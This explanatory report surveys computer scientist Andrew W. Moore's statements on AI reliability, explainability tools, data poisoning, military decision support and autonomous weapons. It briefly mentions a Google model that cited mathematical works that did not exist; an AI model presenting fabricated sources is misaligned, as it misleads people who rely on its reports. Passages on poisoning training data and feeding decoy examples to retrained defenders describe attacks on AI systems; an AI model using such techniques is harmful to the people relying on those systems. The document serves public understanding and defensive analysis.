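# Andrew W. Moore on AI safety, reliability and autonomous weapons

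## Who is Andrew Moore, and in what roles has he spoken about AI risk?

Andrew W. Moore is a computer scientist who works on machine learning and robotics. He has been dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, head of artificial intelligence at Google Cloud, and a member of a US government commission on AI. He was also the first AI adviser to US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American military operations in the Middle East and nearby regions. He now runs Lovelace, a start-up that sells AI to defence and finance customers.

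Since 2016 he has spoken publicly about what can go wrong with AI, nearly always in one of those jobs. Most of his remarks concern practical problems: software that engineers do not yet know how to test, enemies who tamper with it, and a military that adopts it too slowly. He has said far less about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets by themselves, or about people losing control of very capable AI.

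### Career

Moore earned his doctorate at Cambridge in 1991 and joined the Carnegie Mellon faculty in 1993, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Moore Steps Down as Dean of CMU’s School of Computer Science*. Much of his work there was on prediction. In his *Testimony Submitted to the U.S. Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation* (2016), Moore described machine-learning tools that helped emergency-room doctors predict which illnesses they would see as the weather and virus outbreaks changed. Google recruited him in 2006 to open its Pittsburgh office, and he worked on machine learning for its search engine. He returned to Carnegie Mellon as dean in August 2014.

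Moore testified to the Senate as dean on 30 November 2016, at what The Register (2016) described as the first Senate hearing on AI. The witness list in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Announces First Artificial Intelligence Hearing* (2016) also included Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI. Moore's testimony was mostly hopeful and dealt mainly with the supply of AI experts. He argued that the United States was not training enough of them and that universities were struggling to keep the ones they had.

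Moore left Carnegie Mellon at the end of 2018 and ran Google Cloud's AI division from 2019 until January 2023. During those years he also served on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an advisory body that Congress set up in 2018. The NSCAI's 756-page *Final Report*, published in March 2021, lists fifteen members, including Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as chair. A commissioner's vote for a report of that length shows that he found it acceptable as a whole, but it is weaker evidence of his views than his own words would be. Defense One (2021) reported that same month that Moore was concerned about the Chinese government's experiments with surveillance technology and called them Orwellian.

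In May 2022 he testified to the Senate again, this time as a Google executive. The written *Statement of Dr. Andrew Moore* (2022) describes two more, lesser roles. He was a member of the task force for the National AI Research Resource, a plan to give researchers shared computing power and data, and he had advised the Defense Department as one of Google Cloud's leaders.

Moore said in an interview for Defense One's *CENTCOM Hires AI Guru from Google* (2023) that after leaving Google he looked for projects where he could have a big impact. CENTCOM had not advertised for an adviser. Moore contacted the command himself, its chief technology officer said in Breaking Defense's *CENTCOM hires former Google Cloud exec as first-ever AI, robotics advisor*. CENTCOM announced the appointment on 19 April 2023 in *U.S. Central Command Hires Former Google AI Cloud Director Dr. Andrew Moore*. The announcement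 dates his doctorate to 2001, eight years after he joined the Carnegie Mellon faculty, so the university's date is surely the right one. He was to advise on AI, robotics, cloud computing and data analysis, and to work with the command's task forces on unmanned systems.

By then he had founded Lovelace. The company worked out of public view until 28 April 2026, when it announced a product that organises a customer's scattered data so that AI agents can give answers with citations (Lovelace, 2026). Moore told a reporter that he had conceived the idea at Google while installing AI systems in banks, hospitals and factories (SiliconANGLE, *Startup Lovelace targets contextual AI engine at mission-critical use cases*, 2026).

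### His statements, by date

| Date | Occasion | His post | What he talked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2016 | Written testimony to a Senate Commerce subcommittee | Dean at Carnegie Mellon | Training and keeping AI experts; research funding; regulation; the need for a science of AI safety |
| March 2021 | Remarks in Defense One as the NSCAI reported | Commissioner; head of Google Cloud AI | Chinese surveillance |
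| 3 May 2022 | Written statement and oral evidence to the Senate Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity | Head of Google Cloud AI | Defending networks with AI; joining up military data; attacks on AI systems; secure cloud computing |
| April 2023 | Interviews with Defense One and Fox News | CENTCOM adviser; founder of Lovelace | Giving AI tools to front-line staff; autonomous weapons; surveillance |
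| April 2026 | Launch announcement by Lovelace and interview with SiliconANGLE | Chief executive of Lovelace | Accuracy and traceable evidence where errors are costly |

The sources contain a lot about cyber defence and how the Pentagon should adopt AI, but little about autonomous weapons. The 2022 hearing alone has many pages on the first two subjects, including Moore's prepared text and his answers to senators' questions. The 2016 testimony mentions only in passing that autonomous systems already patrol the sea and air for national defence. In 2022 Moore described an imaginary drone attacking an American fleet, but he used it to explain how fast a computer can search through possible routes and did not say whether anyone should build one. The 2023 Fox News interview addresses autonomous weapons directly but quotes only a few lines from him.

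Moore did not mention existential risk (the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control) or a ban on autonomous weapons in either of his Senate statements or in his 2023 remarks to the two outlets. In 2016, he said that deep learning (the training of large, many-layered neural networks) might make possible general AI, meaning AI able to do a wide range of tasks, but he attached no warning to it.

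These gaps are poor evidence that Moore was indifferent or that he agreed with his employer at the time. The 2022 hearing was about cyberspace, and no senator asked him about autonomous weapons or runaway AI. The closest the discussion came to arms control was a question about whether the world needs new rules against cyberattacks on hospitals and pipelines. Another witness, Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University, answered it, and Moore did not add to his answer, according to the transcript of the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on Artificial Intelligence Applications to Operations in Cyberspace* (2022).

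Statements by two other people named Moore can also be mistaken for his. Schuyler Moore became CENTCOM's chief technology officer in 2022 and still held the post in 2023, as CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* notes. She worked for the same command on the same subject and sat beside him in the interview with Fox News. The best-known line from that interview, that there "must and will always" be a human in the loop, is hers, as are most of the quotations in the Breaking Defense article about his appointment. Seven months later, an official called Moore discussed the limits of military AI in Washington Technology's *AI’s military use is limited by maturity concerns, CENTCOM official says* (2023). The speaker could easily be mistaken for the former Google executive, but the article refers to the speaker as "she". Lt. Gen. Richard Moore of the US Air Force also spoke about military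 AI in 2023.

### His interests

In each of his roles, Moore or his employer stood to gain from the advice he gave. He did not hide this, and it does not show whether the advice was good.

In 2016 Moore had a stake in research funding as a university dean. He asked Congress to consider "star grants", awards lasting several years for the top 100 researchers, and more fellowships for graduate students in AI. His own school, which he described to the senators as the country's best in computer science, would have been an obvious candidate for the money.

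By 2022 the interest was commercial, because Google Cloud sold services to the Pentagon. Moore told the senators, "The government needs secure cloud." In his written statement, he praised Vertex AI, Google's toolkit for building AI models, and said that platforms like it need nearly 80% fewer lines of code to train a model. He also described a Google project for the US Navy in which drones photograph ships' hulls and software detects rust. At the hearing he mentioned another partnership, with the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology.

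Still, some of Moore's recommendations had support from Lohn, a witness who did not sell cloud services and who agreed that old computer systems are very difficult to patch. Moore also urged the department to spread its work across several vendors and to favour products that let it move between them, which would make it easier for a customer to leave Google as well as to join. Horvitz, speaking for Microsoft, gave much the same advice about moving to the cloud, but Microsoft also sold cloud services, so his agreement is weaker support.

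The NSCAI had faced the problem a year earlier. Its members included senior people from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, all of which sell cloud services to governments. Moore and Horvitz abstained from voting on the second and eleventh chapters of the final report because of perceived conflicts of interest, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*.

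Moore's stake is more personal today because Lovelace is his own company. It was presenting its work to defence buyers well before its public launch. In August 2024, MacPherson, Moore and Dunne (2024) offered AI for "Intelligence Analysis & Targeting", operational planning and spotting anomalies in *Applied AI in Defense*, a set of slides for an industry conference. Lovelace (2026) said its new advisory board would concentrate first on the finance and defence markets. The board includes H.R. McMaster, a retired general and former US national security adviser, and John Donovan, a director of the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin.

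When Moore argues in 2026 that people must be able to trace an AI system's conclusions back to evidence, he is also describing what his company sells. But he held a similar view as dean, when he had no such product to promote. He told the Senate then that the country needed "a science of safety, dependability, and trust for AI systems". His view deserves more weight because he has held it through three changes of employer.

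### Autonomous weapons, decision support and the human in the loop

An *autonomous weapon*, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. One example is a drone that circles over a battlefield, detects the signal of an air-defence radar and dives on it. An officer decided to launch the drone, and perhaps where and for how long it would fly, but nobody chose that particular radar as the target.

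*Decision support* is AI that sorts data and suggests conclusions, leaving the decision to a person. The two Moores discussed one use with Fox News, finding illegal weapons shipments around Iran. The software first processes large amounts of data on ordinary shipping so that it can pick out vessels that move unusually. Image-recognition software can then review video of those vessels, which Schuyler Moore estimates cuts many hours of an analyst's work to about 45 minutes. The result is a short list of suspicious ships, and a commander decides whether to stop any of them.

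A *human in the loop* is a person who must approve each of a machine's decisions before the machine acts on it. For example, a drone might find and follow a tank by itself but be unable to fire until an operator approves the shot. Unlike the shipping software, this drone can carry out an attack, and only the approval requirement separates it from an autonomous weapon. A software change could remove that requirement without altering the rest of the machine.

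Decision support can come close to the use of force too. Software that helps an analyst with targeting, one of the uses on Lovelace's 2024 slides, doesn't fire weapons itself, but its suggestions may help determine what someone else fires at. How much the person's judgement counts depends on how much time they have, what evidence they can see and how often they reject a suggestion. These conditions vary by command post and by day, so they can't be inferred from the label "decision support".

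In 2016 Moore divided AI into autonomous systems and "cognitive assistants". He usually wanted autonomous systems where people would be too slow or too far away to make the decision. A car with half a second to avoid a collision cannot wait for its driver, and satellites that have lost contact with the ground have to choose what to observe without instructions. His examples of assistants ranged from a phone that gives directions to robot arms that people with spinal injuries control from their wheelchairs. So when Moore calls a system "autonomous", he does not necessarily mean a weapon. In 2022 he used the word for Navy drones that look for rust with cameras and send their findings to a naval analyst, who schedules the repairs.

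## What does he think makes an AI system reliable enough to trust?

In his 2016 testimony, Moore asked for a "science of safety, dependability, and trust" because traditional ways of verifying software do not fully fit "systems that learn and continually improve". The request took up one paragraph of the twelve pages, in a list of gaps that he wanted federal research to fill first. He credited the idea to reports that the White House's National Science and Technology Council had published the month before.

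Engineers verify ordinary software by writing down what it must do and checking the code against that description. For a railway signal, they can show that no sequence of commands turns two conflicting lights green. They have much less to check with machine learning. As Lohn explained at the 2022 hearing, the computer works out its own rules from many examples. Testers can run the system on sample cases and count its mistakes, but the count only applies to cases like the samples. If the system keeps learning after the test, the software in use will differ from the version they tested.

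Moore asked for money to develop new methods and build test beds, controlled settings where engineers can try a system before the public depends on it. He also wanted computer scientists to work with lawyers and social scientists on privacy and ethics, and mentioned that Carnegie Mellon was starting such a programme with a gift from the law firm K&L Gates. These were research proposals, not a test that buyers could apply to a product. He did not name an acceptable error rate then or in his 2019 and 2022 remarks.

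### Asking a model for its reasons

In November 2019 Moore's division at Google Cloud launched Explainable AI, a set of tools that show which parts of the input most affected a model's answer. If a model predicts how long a bike ride will last, the tools score how much the temperature, the day of the week and the start time affected the prediction. If the input is a photograph, they highlight the areas that affected the answer most.

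The scores draw on Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among players who produced a result together, according to BigDATAwire's *Real Progress Being Made in Explaining AI* (2019). In an invented example with two factors, a model predicts 20 minutes for a typical ride, 26 given only today's temperature, 22 given only the day of the week, and 32 given both. Temperature adds 6 minutes when it is included first and 10 when it is included after the day, so its score is the average, 8. The day adds 2 minutes when it is included first and 6 when it is included after temperature, so its score is 4. The two scores add up to the 12-minute difference between the predictions for a typical ride and this one.

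Moore described the method as a long series of "what if" questions. For example, would the network's estimate of a shopper's walking speed have changed without data on the colour of the shopper's shirt?

In The Register's *Explain yourself, mister* (2019), Moore gave an example from Google's own work. A model for detecting lung cancer in chest X-rays was performing much better than his colleagues thought possible. They used explainability tools to find out why, and discovered that doctors had lightly marked the suspected tumour on many of the positive training images. The model had learned to detect the marks, so Google called off the launch.

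An ordinary accuracy test could easily have missed this fault. Test images from the same collection would have carried the same marks, so the model would have scored well until it was used on unmarked X-rays in a hospital. The case supports Moore's view that people must be able to diagnose a safety-critical model when they suspect a mistake, but it also shows how much this depends on someone suspecting one.

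Moore was inconsistent about how much the tools could do. He told the BBC, "The era of black box machine learning is behind us," a remark that BigDATAwire repeated. But he told The Register that explainability was "not a panacea" and that a knowledgeable data scientist could still mistake correlation for causation. The second statement has held up better, because a score shows what a model relied on, but a person still has to decide whether relying on it made sense.

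That year he also made the ethical half of his 2016 agenda more specific. He said that cameras that check whether builders are wearing helmets seem obviously good for safety, but could also lead to inhuman monitoring of workers. Google had decided against selling general facial recognition as a service that customers could build into anything. So a system could work as designed and still fail his test because of how its owner used it.

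### Poisoned data and old machines

The marks on the X-rays got into the training data by accident, but an enemy can also add misleading marks on purpose, which is called data poisoning. For example, a smuggler might get a certain kind of false paperwork into thousands of records of innocent voyages. A model trained on those records may come to treat the paperwork as a sign of innocence.

Moore told the senators in 2022 that five years earlier poisoning had seemed like science fiction, "but it has happened to me". He said he had dealt directly with attacks on Google's systems, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's transcript. He did not say which system the attackers had poisoned, when, or what harm they did. His account is first-hand, but nobody outside Google can use it to judge how common or serious such attacks are. Lohn told the same hearing that there had been only a few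 direct attacks on AI systems, and that he expected more once the systems proved their value on the battlefield.

Moore's main remedy for weak security was to stop building on old machines. An organisation whose computers are 5, 10 and 15 years old has to keep track of the flaws in tens of thousands of models and operating systems. He preferred a shared platform that specialists patch constantly, so that a novice engineer can build on it without being a security expert. He said much of his own AI group's work was on security.

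This is sound advice about break-ins, though Google sold the kind of platform he was recommending. It does less to prevent data poisoning, because training on corrupted records corrupts a model however secure the computer is. Lohn pointed out that developers often adapt existing models and download free datasets, some of which may not be trustworthy. In his written statement, Moore said that accurate, well-curated data was key to hunting for threats, but he gave no procedure for establishing that a dataset is clean.

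### Joining data, and the false alarms that follow

Moore also demanded in 2022 that the Pentagon link its data. In a crisis, he said, nobody should have to call another office to ask what its sensors or databases show. In his written example, one database tracks where shipping containers go, another lists what is in each, and a third records the materials in individual products.

He left out the details, but suppose that three containers leave three different ports for the same country. Their movement records look normal, since thousands of other containers make similar trips. The contents records list pumps in one container, bicycle parts in another and kitchen equipment in the third, which also looks innocent. Software then uses the container numbers to link each journey to its cargo, and the product codes to link each cargo to its materials. The linked records show that all three products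 contain the same unusual metal alloy. No single database could have revealed that somebody might be collecting it.

An analyst would still have to find out whether the pattern came from a covert purchasing scheme or just from an alloy's popularity. A wrong product code could also create a false pattern. With enough containers, many such coincidences will occur, and even a very accurate detector will produce mostly false alarms.

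This illustration uses invented numbers. Among 100,000 containers, 10 carry illegal cargo. A detector catches 99% of the illegal ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Containers | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal cargo | 10 | about 10 |
| Legal cargo | 99,990 | about 1,000 |

Illegal cargo is so rare that only about one alert in a hundred is real, even though the detector is "99% accurate" in both directions. Joining data can help a great deal. If a second detector with the same error rates checks the flagged containers using unrelated evidence, it keeps nearly all of the 10 real cases and only about 10 of the false ones, so about half the remaining alerts are real. But if both detectors rely on the same forged cargo list, the second check adds little.

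Senator Joe Manchin, who chaired the hearing, said that security software already produced more false alarms than analysts could investigate. Horvitz suggested adjusting the threshold to the situation and accepting more false alarms when a miss would have very serious consequences. Moore gave one military result, saying that the Navy's rust-spotting project had "confidence scores of more than 90%" and very few false positives. A confidence score is the software's own estimate of how likely it is to be right. It is weak evidence of real accuracy until it is compared with what inspectors find on the hulls, and Moore gave no such comparison.

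Moore recognized that alerts are useless without people to act on them. "You cannot just magic AI on top of existing systems," he told the senators, and he asked them to support the Pentagon's central AI leaders in changing how the department operates. If software finds 27 new threats, he wrote, a team inside the department has to rank them and deal with them quickly. For the containers, that means deciding beforehand who may open one, how many they can open in a day, and what happens to the rest of the list.

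### A map between the agent and the data

Elemental, a product Lovelace launched in April 2026, is Moore's attempt to build much of this. It is for AI agents, programs that use a large language model to carry out a task in several steps. "You cannot do safety-critical reasoning for agents" with chatbot methods alone, Moore said in CIO's *Startup tackles knowledge graphs to improve AI accuracy* (2026). His example was working out which ships are worth boarding when 500 are due to pass through the Strait of Hormuz in a week and some are carrying Iranian weapons.

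Elemental puts a knowledge graph, a database of facts stored as links between named things, between the agent and the raw records. Gradient Flow's *I talked to Google's former AI head about messy data*, based on a conversation with Moore, sets out four steps:

1. The software takes in tables, PDFs, news feeds and satellite images and converts them to a common form.
2. It decides which records refer to the same thing. "IBM", "International Business Machines" and a supplier number might all be one company, or might not. Engineers call this entity resolution.
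3. It builds the graph. Each ship, owner, captain or port becomes a point, and each relationship becomes a link that carries a record of its source.
4. The agent puts its questions to the graph and gets back a ranked set of facts with their sources, which it can cite in its answer.

A language model helps build the graph, but conventional code searches it, according to CIO. The system also keeps old versions of the graph, so an investigator can later see what it contained when an agent recommended boarding a ship. At the launch, Moore promised that every conclusion could be "traced, tested, and trusted" (quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Lovelace Emerges from Stealth to Deliver Context Engine Builder for Mission-Critical AI*).

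Tracing is the best supported of the three. The evidence for accuracy comes from the company. At the launch, Lovelace (2026) advertised "over 99.5% entity accuracy", while Moore told SiliconANGLE, "You can't afford to have errors in your entity graph." Those two statements are hard to reconcile at scale. YottaGraph, the company's graph of public information, covers more than 60 million entities, so an error rate of half a percent would mean 300,000 errors. Gradient Flow notes that people can't check the matches by hand once a graph holds many millions of facts.

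In June, Lovelace (2026) published a test on 12 finance and business research tasks. A small language model that could consult only YottaGraph matched Google's Gemini Deep Research Max at less than 1% of the cost, on a marking scheme that covered factual accuracy, rigour, use of evidence and citations. In July, Lovelace (2026) reported a similar result on 18 investment-banking scenarios with a model running on local hardware, for about one cent of electricity per report against roughly $7. But matching another AI system does not show how often either is right, and none of the tasks involved an enemy trying to deceive the software.

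The company put the method, prompts and sample reports from the June test online, so outsiders can repeat it. So far, outsiders have offered only opinions. R.V. Guha, a technical fellow at Microsoft, told CIO that Moore's team had done clever things to make the system scale, and that he expected the approach to be normal within a year. In *Engineering Determinism*, Shimmin (2026) repeated the 99.5% figure without testing it and warned that "garbage in, garbage out" still applies. Shimmin's employer, Futurum, discloses that it works with many technology companies, including ones he writes about.

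Citations do let readers catch some serious errors. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* describes a Google model that cited mathematical works which did not exist or did not contain the stated result. Anyone who looked them up would have noticed. Similarly, an officer who reads that a ship visited an Iranian port can check the port record.

Other errors can pass that check. If the captain forged the cargo list, the citation leads to a real document with false contents. Five news stories may look like five pieces of evidence when they all repeat one mistaken report. Elemental also estimates the strongest connections without following every path. This makes it fast, but it can miss a link that would have cleared the ship, and the list of sources wouldn't show the omission.

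Mistaken identity is especially awkward because it can occur even when every citation is genuine. If the software merges two ships with similar names, half the citations may concern the wrong ship. Chalef (2026), in *Citation Needed*, argues that graphs built by language models lose track of their sources when entities merge, when the model combines several facts into one, or when newer information overturns older claims. Chalef sells a competing product, but the problem he describes follows from how such graphs work. It therefore makes sense to grade facts and citations separately, as Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do for AI research tools in *DRACO*.

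### Repair within hours

Moore wants the people who use an AI tool to be able to change it quickly. In 2022 he told the senators that, when a major new attack appears, a team should assemble within about an hour and build a system to counter it in "ideally less than a day". The team would then spend a week or two double-checking the patches and studying what went wrong. He wrote that Google's standard was a patch well within 24 hours and a permanent solution in two weeks. In 2023 he told Defense One that front-line users should be able to fix their tools within hours, instead of waiting three months for a vendor.

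He had learned this from work against money laundering, where criminals quickly adapted to every new method of catching them. A tool that was accurate in January may be useless by March if the other side has changed its behaviour, and anyone who spent those three months testing it carefully would then certify a tool that no longer works. Delay is a problem in cyber defence too. Lohn warned that the world could become more dangerous if people found flaws and wrote patches faster than organisations could install them.

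Lohn also explained that organisations hesitate to install patches because a patch may break the system it is meant to protect. Retraining a learning system to recognise a new trick can also make it worse at something it used to do well, without any visible sign. And an enemy who knows that the defenders retrain within hours can feed them misleading examples. Moore told the senators about poker programs that disguise their strategy to counter opponents who are learning from their play. A smuggler could similarly mislead the defenders with a few decoy ships.

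The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, as updated in January 2023, requires new testing when developers change an autonomous weapon after its initial operational tests. This includes regression tests, which repeat earlier checks to confirm that the safety features still work. The directive calls for automating those tests where feasible, so the rule need not delay every change by months. Moore's timetable is much easier to defend for software that ranks ships for an analyst, because that software is not a weapon and a bad update would be more likely to waste a search party's time than to hurt anyone.

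The test beds he asked for in 2016 could make it safer still. A command could keep a stock of past cases with known answers, including old deceptions and ordinary innocent traffic, and run every repaired tool against them before anyone relies on it. With automation this might take an hour. The tests would show whether the repair had damaged the tool's handling of familiar cases, but not how it would handle a new trick. Moore has not connected the two proposals himself. In the schedule he gave the senators, double-checking comes after the new system is built, but he did not specify what tests the system must pass before people start to use it.

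## Should a machine decide to kill, and does he support a ban on autonomous weapons?

Moore has said that people are right to worry about autonomous weapons and that humans should keep the final authority over military AI. He is not known to have publicly supported or opposed a ban. He also has not explained whether final authority means approving every attack or only deciding when to switch a weapon on, and much of the dispute over these weapons depends on that difference.

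### The 2023 interview

Moore made his most direct comment in a Fox News interview when CENTCOM hired him in April 2023. He said there was "huge amounts of concern, rightly so," about what autonomous weapons could lead to, and that he had "never once heard anyone from the U.S. military suggest" that creating them was wise.

So he shares the concern, but did not say which consequences worried him or what governments should do about them. His remark about the military describes his own conversations. He made no promise about policy and did not say how he would have answered an officer who did suggest it.

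In that interview, Schuyler Moore was the one who promised that a human will always be in the loop. She wanted AI to improve people's decisions without taking them over. Fox News writes that she and Andrew Moore agreed that the military aims to keep people in charge, but that is a reporter's summary of an aim and is weaker than her promise.

She also supplied most of their example about weapons shipments around Iran. Andrew Moore added that software needs a lot of data to learn what normal shipping looks like. If the software flagged a freighter that stopped for six hours one night off the coast of Yemen, and a commander sent a boarding party that found only rice, the mistake would delay the crew by an afternoon.

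The same software could help a commander decide whether to sink the ship. The commander would then need much better evidence, because nobody can undo a mistaken sinking. The example shows how AI can narrow a search, but not how much a commander should rely on the result before killing someone.

Fox News expected similar efforts for air traffic, where there is far less time to check. In July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. Its captain gave the order within minutes, after crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although the ship's computer had recorded it climbing. A human was in the loop, but he did not have the time or the correct information to make a good decision.

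### Where he draws the line between people and machines

In 2016, Moore divided AI into assistants and autonomous systems, which he said make "low level decisions" by themselves. One partly military example was a group of satellites that, when cut off from the ground, had to weigh what to observe against protecting their sensors from an energy attack. He expected AI to work closely with people making judgements about national intelligence.

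He put weapons in neither group, but his two reasons for autonomy, too little time and no contact, apply to some of them. A ship's gun may have seconds to stop a missile, and enemy jamming may cut a drone's radio link. A planned strike on a building usually involves neither problem, so it would belong with the assistants. If Moore meant these reasons as a general rule, they would support letting the gun fire by itself and perhaps the drone too.

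His comments were more restrictive in March 2018, when the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made him co-chair of a task force on AI and national security. CNAS (2018) quoted him as saying it was central that such systems empower people without replacing them, and that they should work in a way that "keeps ultimate decision authority with the human". This is the closest he has come to Schuyler Moore's promise, which she made five years later.

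The word "ultimate" is open to interpretation. An officer who approves each shot has ultimate authority, but arguably so does one who switches on an automatic gun for ten minutes and can switch it off again, even if the gun picks every target.

Moore accepts the second kind of control in at least one field, cyber defence. In 2022 he told the Senate Armed Services Committee that defending a network means watching for millions of known attacks every second, and that "you cannot possibly afford to use humans for that". Later in the hearing he predicted that one person would do the work of 10,000, but that cyber defence would still need "quite an army of humans". In this arrangement people build, direct and repair the defences, while software decides what to block.

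That is reasonable for computer networks, because an administrator can restore a connection that the software blocked by mistake. This doesn't make the same arrangement acceptable when a mistake kills someone, and Moore did not claim that it does.

At the same hearing, Moore described an imaginary drone that shows how speed could make that distinction harder to maintain. The "lowly drone" attacks an American battle fleet that far outguns it. But within a second it can search more than a trillion possible routes, including ones that use the sun's position or a flock of seagulls to mislead the defenders. It then has to beat the fleet only in whichever of those situations is worst for the fleet.

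If, hypothetically, one route in a billion gets past the guns, a drone that picks a route at random will almost certainly fail. But a trillion routes include about a thousand that work, and the drone needs to find only one. The search depends on how accurately the drone models the fleet, however. If the model underestimates how fast a gun can turn, a route may seem best only because of that error.

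Moore's drone would not have to be an autonomous weapon, because an officer could choose the ship and leave only the route to the software. The fleet faces a harder decision, because it has to respond to an attack that a computer designed to be as confusing as possible. If a missile appears 30 kilometres away and flies at one kilometre per second, the crew has 30 seconds to respond. An operator who needs ten seconds to approve each shot can stop only three missiles in that time, so a fourth would get through. Moore did not say whether the fleet's guns should be allowed to fire without approval.

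### Maven, Google and surveillance drones

Moore co-chaired the CNAS task force with Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence. Business Insider reported in 2018 that Work had been a driving force behind Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to find objects of interest in drone video. Moore was no longer on the task force's published list of members by August 2021, when CNAS (2021) named Sarah Sewall as Work's new co-chair.

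Over 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Maven, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to seek renewal of the contract, according to The Next Web's *Google Cloud’s new AI head comes with his own ties* (2018), and in June 2018 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. Three months later, Google announced it was hiring Moore. A former employee told Business Insider that this was "like a punch in the face" to those who had signed the letter.

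Business Insider also quoted a 2017 talk in which Moore said that the United States could afford to watch "pretty much the whole" world with autonomous drones. He immediately added that he was not saying anyone would want to. He was describing what was technically possible with camera drones. In the same talk he discussed digital assistants that could support commanders' decisions by giving them a fuller picture of a battle without overloading them.

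In 2023 Moore told Defense One that he had done some work on Maven, without saying what or when. He called its approach "a dramatic step forward" because it let people close to a mission shape their own tools. He makes the same argument for repairing software within hours. He praised how the Pentagon developed Maven, but did not discuss what commanders should do with its results.

In February 2024 Schuyler Moore told Bloomberg that CENTCOM had used Maven's software to help find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria that month, and that people checked its suggestions at each step. It is not known whether Andrew Moore had any part in this. But the strikes show that the tools he recommends can contribute directly to the use of force, even when a person makes every decision.

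The weapons pledge was in force throughout Moore's time at Google Cloud, but it was a company rule, and he is not known to have written or defended it. Google dropped it in February 2025, two years after he left. In May 2026 the Pentagon listed Google among eight companies with agreements to supply AI for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Staff have resigned again. In *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, Biddle (2026) reported in October that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, had left over military contracts. Alex Turner, another former researcher there, describes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* how he tried and failed to stop the deal from inside.

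### Did nobody in the military want them?

The American military had not ruled out autonomous weapons by April 2023, although Moore's remark might suggest that it had. Only he knows what he had heard by then.

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon had revised that January, allows autonomous weapons. It requires designs that let commanders and operators use "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as quoted in The Convergence's *Do Androids Dream of Electric War*, but it does not require a human in the loop. An officer who launches a radar-hunting drone could exercise appropriate judgment by choosing the area, the hours and the type of target, without approving each attack. Schuyler Moore's promise therefore went further than the written policy.

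The directive also requires senior officials to review most proposals for such weapons before development begins and again before the military uses them. This procedure suggests that the Pentagon expected some proposals.

Some weapons already met the definition. The Aegis system on American warships can detect, select and fire at incoming missiles automatically if its crew puts it in that mode. In CSET's *Remarks for the Panel “The Moral Challenges of AI and War”*, a former operator says that Aegis and the Tomahawk missile were then among the military's most autonomous weapons. Moore may have been thinking only of machines that hunt people, which would make his claim more plausible, but he did not say so.

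Senior figures had also publicly discussed developing lethal autonomous weapons. The Convergence quotes a congressional briefing which says that some defence leaders think the United States may be "compelled" to develop them if its competitors do. Robert Work went further in January 2021 at a public meeting of the NSCAI, which he served as vice-chair and Moore as a commissioner. Reuters reported that Work said autonomous weapons might make fewer mistakes than people, and that it was a moral imperative to at least explore the idea. Work had left the Pentagon by then, so Moore's remark may still be literally true, but it was a poor guide to the debate among people he worked with.

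Four months after the interview, the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones and other systems within two years, mainly to offset China's larger forces. "Autonomous" here often means that a machine can navigate by itself, and officials said the programme would follow Directive 3000.09. Replicator therefore doesn't prove Moore was wrong about weapons that choose their own targets, but it shows strong demand for machines that could become such weapons with a software change. By the August 2025 deadline, the Pentagon had fielded hundreds of systems instead of thousands, and it has since moved the work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group.

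The military has since gone further and is testing fully autonomous weapons, which Bateman and Manson (2026) discuss in *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine*.

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, wanted assurances from the Pentagon that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government rejected any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). Claude was reportedly still in use in American military operations during the dispute, according to S&P Global's *Generative AI Digest* (2026). An appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September. A California court had found a parallel designation unconstitutional in August, but the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law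 firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

An army may refuse such limits because it objects to a contractor setting its rules, even if it has no plans to build the weapons. Still, the Pentagon fought hard to keep the option. Moore has made no known comment on the dispute, and a remark from 2023 cannot be treated as one.

### The arguments over a ban

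The NSCAI's 2021 report opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons. The commission argued that people could authorise and lawfully use well-tested autonomous weapons, that inspectors had no reliable way to check compliance with a ban, and that Russia and China would probably break any commitment they made. It wanted one firm limit, that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons, and urged the United States to seek the same commitment from Russia and China.

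This argument is in chapter 4 of the report. Moore reportedly abstained on chapters 2 and 11, so there is no sign that he abstained on this one. He may have agreed with all of it, or had reservations he thought too small to justify a dissent. The position is the commission's, and no statement has been found in which Moore defends it in his own name.

Supporters of a ban have a strong argument about scale. If an operator spends one minute reviewing each attack, 10,000 attacks require about 167 hours. Without the review, one person can order all 10,000 at once. A small group could then kill a great many people without having to persuade thousands of soldiers, some of whom might have refused. Errors would multiply too. If the software mistakes a certain farm vehicle for a rocket launcher, every drone that runs it can make the same mistake on the same day. Stephen Goose of Human Rights Watch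 said in his *Remarks to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that fully autonomous weapons would be a new method of warfare and not just a new type of armament, and the argument about scale is one way to understand his claim.

Speed is another danger. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Paul Scharre, who ran the task force that Moore co-chaired, draws a comparison with stock trading programs, which have sometimes reacted to one another and caused a crash before anyone could intervene. Two armies' weapons could similarly escalate a minor clash into what he calls a "flash war". An exchange can halt trading after a crash, but nobody can stop both sides of a war at once.

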